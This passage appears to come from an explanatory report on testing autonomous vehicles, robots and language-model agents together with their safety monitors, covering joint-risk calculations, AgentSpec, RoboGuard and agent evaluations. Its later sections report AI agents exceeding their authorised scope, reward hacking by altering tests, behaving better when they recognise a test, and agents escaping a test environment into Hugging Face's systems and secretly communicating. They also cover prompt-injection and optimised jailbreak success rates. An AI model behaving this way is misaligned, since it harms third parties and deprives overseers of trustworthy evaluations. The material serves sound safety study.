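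Unlike a search for collisions, a search for rule violations does not reward crashes that other drivers caused, because the rules constrain only the tested car. It also finds runs in which the tested car failed to brake when it should have and avoided a crash only because the car ahead sped up. Engineers can check which part of the rule the car broke, such as the part about following distance or sideways movement.

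Such a search tests the main controller against the rules. To test the monitor, engineers would have to search for runs in which the simulator records a violation but the monitor does not react. They also need some searches that ignore the rules and look directly for harm, because a search based on the distance rule would never reveal that the warehouse vehicle's load can topple in a bend.

Engineers can also build tests from the monitor's interventions in service. Ferreira and colleagues recommend storing the data that a monitor flags as unsafe, to retrain the main controller and build future test sets. Engineers can recreate the scene of an intervention in a simulator and run it without the monitor to estimate whether the intervention was necessary. They can then vary the speeds and positions to produce many similar cases.

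However, the records contain only the hazards that the monitor detected. If the monitor misses a worker and the vehicle happens to pass safely, nobody stores the scene because it looks like any other uneventful delivery. Retraining on recorded interventions may therefore mostly teach the main controller to avoid hazards that the monitor already handles well.

### The joint risk

An accident requires the main controller to create a hazard and the monitor to miss it:

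accident rate = rate of hazards × probability that the monitor misses a hazard, given that it has occurred

A monitor that reacts too late also counts as missing the hazard. The formula leaves out accidents that the monitor itself causes, which engineers have to add separately.

The monitor's miss rate must be estimated for the conditions in which hazards occur. Hazards are not a random sample of situations, and a shared cause such as glare may affect both the main controller and the monitor. Engineers who measured the miss rate mostly in good light would underestimate the joint risk. A better method is to divide the hazards into types, multiply the probability of each type by the monitor's miss rate for it, and add up the results.

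Suppose the warehouse vehicle's main controller creates a sensor-related hazard on 2 missions in 100,000, and the monitor misses 30% of these. Other hazards occur on 8 missions in 100,000, and the monitor misses 1% of them. Testing and retraining the main controller then cuts the other hazards tenfold but leaves the sensor-related ones unchanged.

| Per million missions | Hazards before | Share that the monitor misses | Accidents before | Hazards after | Accidents after |
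|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-related | 20 | 30% | 6.0 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Other | 80 | 1% | 0.8 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100 | | 6.8 | 28 | 6.08 |

Hazards fall by 72%, but accidents fall only from 6.8 to 6.08 per million missions, or about 11%. The monitor's overall miss rate rises from 6.8% to 21.7%, even though the monitor is unchanged. Engineers who assumed a constant miss rate of 6.8% would predict 1.9 accidents per million missions, less than a third of the true figure.

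Engineers relying on the monitor's records would have favoured the less useful repair. Before retraining, the monitor would have intervened about 93 times in a million missions, 85% of them for hazards unrelated to the sensors. But sensor-related hazards caused 88% of the accidents. If the engineers had instead halved the share of sensor-related hazards that the monitor misses, for example by giving it a different type of sensor, accidents would have fallen by 44%.

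Retraining can even increase the number of accidents. Suppose it also teaches the vehicle to drive faster when its camera detects nothing ahead, and sensor-related hazards rise from 20 to 30 per million missions. Total hazards still fall from 100 to 38, so the main controller looks much safer when engineers test it alone. But accidents rise by about a third, from 6.8 to 9.08 per million missions.

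*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) reports simulations of a vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that triggers emergency action. Improving the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective. In some cases, further training made the controller safer by itself but the whole vehicle less safe. The paper describes the work as an initial exploration, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

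Engineers should therefore remeasure the miss rates after each retraining, using hazards that the new controller creates. Old test cases may no longer be representative, because the new controller may avoid most of the earlier hazards and fail in other ways.

Simulation is almost essential for testing the monitor. By the zero-failure rule, engineers must test it on about 300 hazards of a given type without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of that type. In service, the retrained vehicle in the first example would need about 37 million missions to produce 300 of the other hazards. A search in simulation can produce that many much faster, but engineers then have to correct for its bias towards extreme cases, and the simulator has to reproduce the monitor's sensors well.

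### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers cannot validly estimate the joint risk by multiplying the main controller's failure probability by the monitor's. The product is correct only if the two channels fail independently, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that nobody can assume this.

Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, gives the correct formula in *Architecture Arguments and Confidence*. The probability that two systems both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance term, which is positive if situations that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. The same applies to a system and its monitor. Suppose the sun is low on 1% of deliveries. On those, the main controller creates a hazard 1% of the time and the monitor is unable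 to detect hazards 30% of the time. On all other deliveries, the controller creates a hazard 0.01% of the time and the monitor is unable to detect hazards 1% of the time. Multiplying the two average failure rates gives 2.6 accidents per million deliveries, but the true rate is about 31 per million.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for very simple monitors. They ask how likely the monitor is to contain any fault, rather than how often it fails. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* calls a fault-free monitor "perfect", meaning that it will never fail in operation. A perfect monitor must always do what the safety argument requires, but it doesn't have to do everything its users might want.

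Let p_A be the probability that the main controller creates a hazard on a randomly chosen mission, and p_B the probability that the monitor is not perfect. Then

probability of an accident on a mission ≤ p_A × p_B

A perfect monitor never misses a hazard, so an accident can happen only if the monitor is imperfect. Whether it is imperfect was fixed when its developers finished it and does not depend on the mission. For known values of p_A and p_B, a hazard arising on a mission and the monitor being imperfect are therefore independent events, and engineers may multiply their probabilities. The product is an upper limit on the probability of an accident because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every hazard.

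If the main controller creates a hazard on 1 mission in 10,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor is imperfect, accidents occur on at most 1 mission in a million. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about three million missions without an accident. Showing the main controller's hazard rate takes only about 30,000 missions without a hazard, and the figure for the monitor comes from proofs and reviews of its simple design. This approach also avoids the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found, because retraining the main controller cannot make a perfect monitor imperfect.

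The monitor must be extremely simple, engineers must have analysed it extensively, and there must be a safe state that it can bring the system to by itself. Hardware failures need a separate calculation, because even a program without mistakes stops working when its processor fails.

Many monitors for autonomous systems do not meet these conditions. The warehouse monitor in the worked example misses 30% of sensor-related hazards, so it is certainly imperfect and p_B is 1. The formula then shows only that there are no more accidents than hazards. The argument suits a monitor like the second channel in Elektra, which checks commands against explicit rules using reliable information about signals and points. It is much harder to apply to a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians.

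Even for a simple monitor, it is hard to justify a value such as 1 in 100 for p_B. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. If ten earlier monitors were perfect, the reasoning that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods would still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is not. Using 1 in 12 for p_B would still reduce the limit twelvefold. However, this reasoning assumes that the earlier monitors were perfect, and operating experience can only show that they have not failed so far.

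A deeper objection to multiplying the estimates of p_A and p_B is that the same mistake may affect both. For example, the developers of the main controller and of the monitor may both have assumed that the floor is dry. An assessor who learned that p_A was worse than expected would then have reason to doubt the monitor too.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third number, C, the probability that a shared mistake defeats both parts. If the assessor's doubts about the two are otherwise independent, the limit becomes

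C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

where p_A and p_B are now the assessor's average estimates if there is no such mistake. If C is only 1 in 100,000, the limit in the example rises from 1 to about 11 accidents per million missions. This is pessimistic, because it assumes that a shared mistake would cause an accident on every mission. Still, few assessors could honestly claim that the chance of a mistaken shared assumption is below 1 in 100,000.

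Zhao and colleagues continue this work with a "quasi-perfect" monitor, whose failure probability is too small to matter in practice. This claim is more realistic, but the dependence between the assessor's beliefs remains a difficulty.

Littlewood and Rushby also extend their analysis to monitors that act when they should not. A needless intervention may itself be dangerous, for example in an aircraft. The main controller's low failure probability does not reduce this risk, because the monitor can cause an accident while the main controller is working properly.

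### The 2026 agenda

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose combining testing, formal verification and runtime assurance for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose neural networks such as language models. They would surround the network with parts that engineers can check, including a monitor that switches the system to a simple, verified controller, instead of trying to prove the network itself correct.

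In their plan, verification and testing each use the other's results. Verification produces the monitor's rules and suggests where tests might find failures. Engineers use counterexamples from the tests to correct the rules, and use test results to help set thresholds that no proof can supply. For the warehouse vehicle, a proof could justify the stopping-distance formula, and tests would measure the vehicle's actual response time and braking rate. Records from operation then show whether those values still hold. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold from testing remains an empirical estimate, even when the rule that uses it has been proved.

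All of this relies on an explicit description of the surroundings, which lists objects, their positions and how they relate to one another. The planner, the tests and the monitor would all use this description, which makes their results easier to compare. But if it left something out, such as a pedestrian, both the planner and the monitor would miss it. Zheng and colleagues recognise that a system can reason correctly from a wrong description, and recommend recording the uncertainty and origin of each entry.

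They identify four main research problems:

- turning informal requirements, such as "keep a safe distance", into precise rules
- making sure that the explicit description matches the physical world
- combining proofs, test results and field data into one argument without reducing them to a single score
- keeping that argument valid as the software and its surroundings change

Zheng and colleagues would start with tasks whose results a program can check, such as testing whether a set of rules is consistent. They would then combine evidence across whole systems, and after that certify complete vehicles or robots together with their monitors. They would try to prove properties of large foundation models directly only at the end. The agenda reports no experiments of its own, so it is not yet known how well the parts work together.

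Zheng and colleagues propose giving each component a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If a new version still satisfies its contract, engineers might need to recheck only that component. But a retrained controller could send commands in the same format, within the same limits and just as promptly, and still raise the joint risk by creating more of the hazards that the monitor misses. To rule this out, the contract would also have to limit how often the controller creates each type of hazard, and engineers would have to retest that limit for every new version.

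## Robots and software agents run by language models

A language model, a neural network that generates text, can be the main controller of an autonomous system. Zheng and colleagues would let such a model interpret a scene or draft a plan, but not control a vehicle directly. Many developers give the model more control by connecting it to tools, which are programs it can call to drive a robot to a room, send an email or run code. In such a system, called an agent, the model writes a tool call, and another program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished.

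What the user types is part of an agent's specification, and it can be ambiguous. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user means their son, but they may also have a new colleague called Bob.

The request checker in the LAAS robot had to check only a limited set of requests, while an agent that writes and runs its own code can do almost anything its computer permits.

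Data can also act as commands. Whereas a bad laser reading may mislead a warehouse vehicle, text on a web page can redirect an agent to a different task, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The start-up Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on recent models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the probability of compromise ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

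### Simulated tools

Testing an agent safely requires simulated tools, such as a banking tool that moves no real money, but writing a realistic simulation of every tool takes a lot of work. ToolEmu, a test system from 2023, avoided this work by having a second language model generate the tools' replies, such as an account balance when the agent requested one. ToolEmu covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases, and it assessed the agent's safety automatically. The generated replies may differ from those of real tools, for example by accepting a payment that a real bank would refuse.

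Later test sets focus on particular kinds of harm. RedCode-Exec contains 750 instructions to run risky code, 30 in each of 25 categories. SafeAgentBench gives a household robot dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, along with harmless versions, such as pouring it onto a houseplant. The harmless tasks let testers measure how much useful work a safety measure blocks.

By 2026, developers and government institutes were testing whether agents stay within their assigned tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models in a simulated computer network, with simulated tool calls and no access to real systems. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports how often the models went beyond their task and completed a simulated attack on third-party software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task. The model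 fails the test if it goes beyond the authorised target.

| Share of runs in which the model failed | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's test | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The newer model, Astra, looks much safer in one test and much more dangerous in the other. The scenarios differed, and small changes in wording can greatly affect results. When AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, the behaviour became much less common. OpenAI had also designed its test around an earlier incident. Developers have usually tried to remove the weaknesses they know about, so a good result on one of these may not carry over to others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

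### Who judges the run

A program can check whether a simulated bank sent money to the wrong account. A program that decides whether an agent exceeded its authority is harder to write, so testers often use another language model as the test oracle. That model may make so many mistakes that the test results are unreliable.

OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose a model seriously misbehaves in 54 of 54,000 runs. An oracle that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs produces about 588 flags, of which only 49 are correct. If the misbehaviour then halves, the flags fall only to about 564. The number of flags could also nearly halve with no change in misbehaviour, if the oracle wrongly flagged fewer runs. People therefore have to read a sample of the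 runs, including some that the oracle passed, to tell whether misbehaviour has changed.

Researchers can read more of the output when a test is smaller. Wang and colleagues examined every program that their rules flagged in the RedCode-Exec tests, and several members of the team cross-checked the judgements.

An agent may also exploit the oracle. A coding agent told to make a set of tests pass might alter the tests instead of repairing the program. This is an example of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. In Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testers who count only the tasks marked complete would greatly overestimate how much work Gemini 3.8 Flash did.

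### AgentSpec

Elektra, the Austrian railway interlocking, checked each command against explicit rules before it took effect. AgentSpec does the same for an agent's tool calls. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the intervention. This one covers the transfer to Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
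```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to approve the payment. Other rules stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or prompt the language model to reconsider. Prompting the model to reconsider is the weakest protection because it relies on the component that proposed the unsafe action.

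In the RedCode-Exec tests, the agent refused many of the 750 risky instructions but tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%, apparently because they leave out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the bug it had been told to write. They judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. A user would therefore have had to approve about one harmless program for every five that should have been blocked. The experiment didn't include ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

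Without rules, the household robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, but the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test sets. The results therefore show that a dozen rules can cover 250 known household dangers (a single rule, about pouring, handled 96 of them), but not how well the rules would work against dangers that nobody had described.

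Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules from a tenth of the cases, then tested them on the rest. For the household robot, 96% of the tasks these rules stopped were dangerous, but they stopped only 71% of the dangerous tasks. One rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot watering plants. Another would have let the robot put a kettle full of wine on the stove. In the coding tests, some rules protected only the files named in the examples. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating such rules as drafts and checking each one against the system's requirements and observed behaviour.

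### RoboGuard

A robot that moves between buildings needs rules about particular places, and nobody can write these in advance for buildings the robot has never entered. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, therefore designed RoboGuard to write them during operation. The engineers supply a few general rules, such as "do not harm others", and the robot builds a map of regions and objects as it explores. A language model reads the general rules and the map, and writes formulas such as

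G(!goto(region_1))

G means "always", so the formula forbids the robot from ever going to region 1. A conventional program then checks the planner's proposal step by step and rejects it if it violates a formula. If the robot discovers a person, RoboGuard can add a formula that forbids driving at them. The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's request, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly.

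The researchers tested seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit, each with ten wordings and in three kinds of simulated surroundings. The simulation reproduced only the map, not the physics of driving.

| How the user made the request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| In wording optimised to get past the planner's refusals | 92.3% | 2.3% |
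| In wording optimised with access to RoboGuard's formulas and map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, all 35 harmful requests in optimised wording succeeded without RoboGuard, and none succeeded with it. By the zero-failure rule, 35 independent trials without a failure would exclude only failure rates above about 8%, but these trials were not independent because they reworded the same seven tasks.

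RoboGuard blocked none of the harmless tasks. But these were easy cases, such as inspecting a plant or finding a place to sit, and few came close to a forbidden action. A harder test of whether it allows harmless tasks would be asking the robot to find a hammer for a carpenter. Ravichandran and colleagues found that some failures occurred because the monitor has to recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon.

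RoboGuard's checking program provably always enforces the formulas that a language model writes, but nobody can prove that the model will write the right ones. When the model could not reason step by step before answering, unsafe plans in the simulated office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The monitor and the planner also shared a map and ran on the same language model, GPT-4o, so RoboGuard lacked the independence that a safety bag is supposed to have.

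The general rules also seem easy to replace. In further simulations, the researchers adapted them for a disaster-response robot by dropping the rule about privacy and adding one against obstructing first responders. Unsafe plans in response to optimised requests fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, and the robot still completed every harmless task. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the exact figures may not hold for current robots because newer models might write better formulas and newer attackers might find better wordings.

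### Harm without a distance

The warehouse vehicle's monitor can measure the distance to a worker and calculate when to brake. AgentSpec has a similar rule that adjusts a car's driving if the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away. But a monitor has no such measurement for checking whether a payment is going to the right Bob. Deleting a file can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the file contains and whether anyone has a copy.

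Designers therefore often resort to lists of approved recipients, protected files or trusted websites. These lists provide no margin to measure how close an agent is to a violation. An agent can go from a safe state to an irreversible loss in a single call, without the warning state that the vehicle passes through before it gets too close to someone. The lack of a margin also makes falsification harder, because the optimiser can't rank runs by how close they came to leaking a password.

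Some invariants use numbers. For example, a monitor could limit an agent to $200 of payments a day or 20 deleted files an hour. This would limit the damage, although the monitor would not detect a wrong payment.

A monitor can hold a software agent's email or payment until someone approves it, but it can't pause a skidding vehicle. Stopping is usually safer for a software agent too, though an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable.

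### Tests that the model recognises

A language model's training text includes much about how people test AI systems, so the model may recognise that its current task is a test. The test results could then be misleading if the model behaves differently in real use.

In 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Anthropic's model said or otherwise indicated that it recognised a test about 13% of the time, and that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests therefore explained only part of its good behaviour. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made ethical principles more prominent in the model's reasoning, rather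 than giving it a motive to deceive.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This trend makes good test results harder to interpret, although the evidence does not establish the newsletter's conclusion that, unless OpenAI changes course, its future models will recognise every test. Counting only the cases in which a model mentions the test would underestimate how often models recognise tests because, as OpenAI notes, such reasoning may not remain visible in what the model writes.

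Suppose an agent causes harm on none of the tasks it recognises as tests and on 1% of all others. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in real use. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Test inputs that seem to the engineers to match the operational profile may still differ from real tasks in some detail that the model picks up.

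Testers can reduce the difference by using tasks from real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. They can also monitor the agent after release. OpenAI has added automated monitoring for misbehaviour whenever customers' agents use tools with GPT-6 Astra. A rule check such as AgentSpec's has the advantage of blocking a forbidden call whether or not the model classifies the situation as a test. But engineers still need a realistic failure rate to estimate how often the agent will do something the rules don't cover.

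### Test environments that are not sealed

A simulated vehicle can hit a simulated worker without hurting anyone because the simulator doesn't control a real vehicle. But a software agent's test environment usually runs on real computers, and an agent that gets out of it may reach other people's systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

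Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for only six days in total and covered only events up to 13 July. They also state that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* mentions incidents at Anthropic similar to this one.

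Communication between agents also undermines the test, because agents that share what they have learned may succeed or fail together. Testers who counted 1,200 such agents as 1,200 independent results would greatly overstate their evidence.

AISI avoided the danger by simulating every tool call, so there was no real network to reach. Simulation may make the test less realistic, however, and a model may more easily recognise an unconvincing imitation as a test. Connecting more real software can make the test more realistic, but it also creates more possible ways for the model to reach systems outside the test.

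Capable software agents therefore need a monitor during testing as well as in operation. After the incident, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run, and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. According to Axios, researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.
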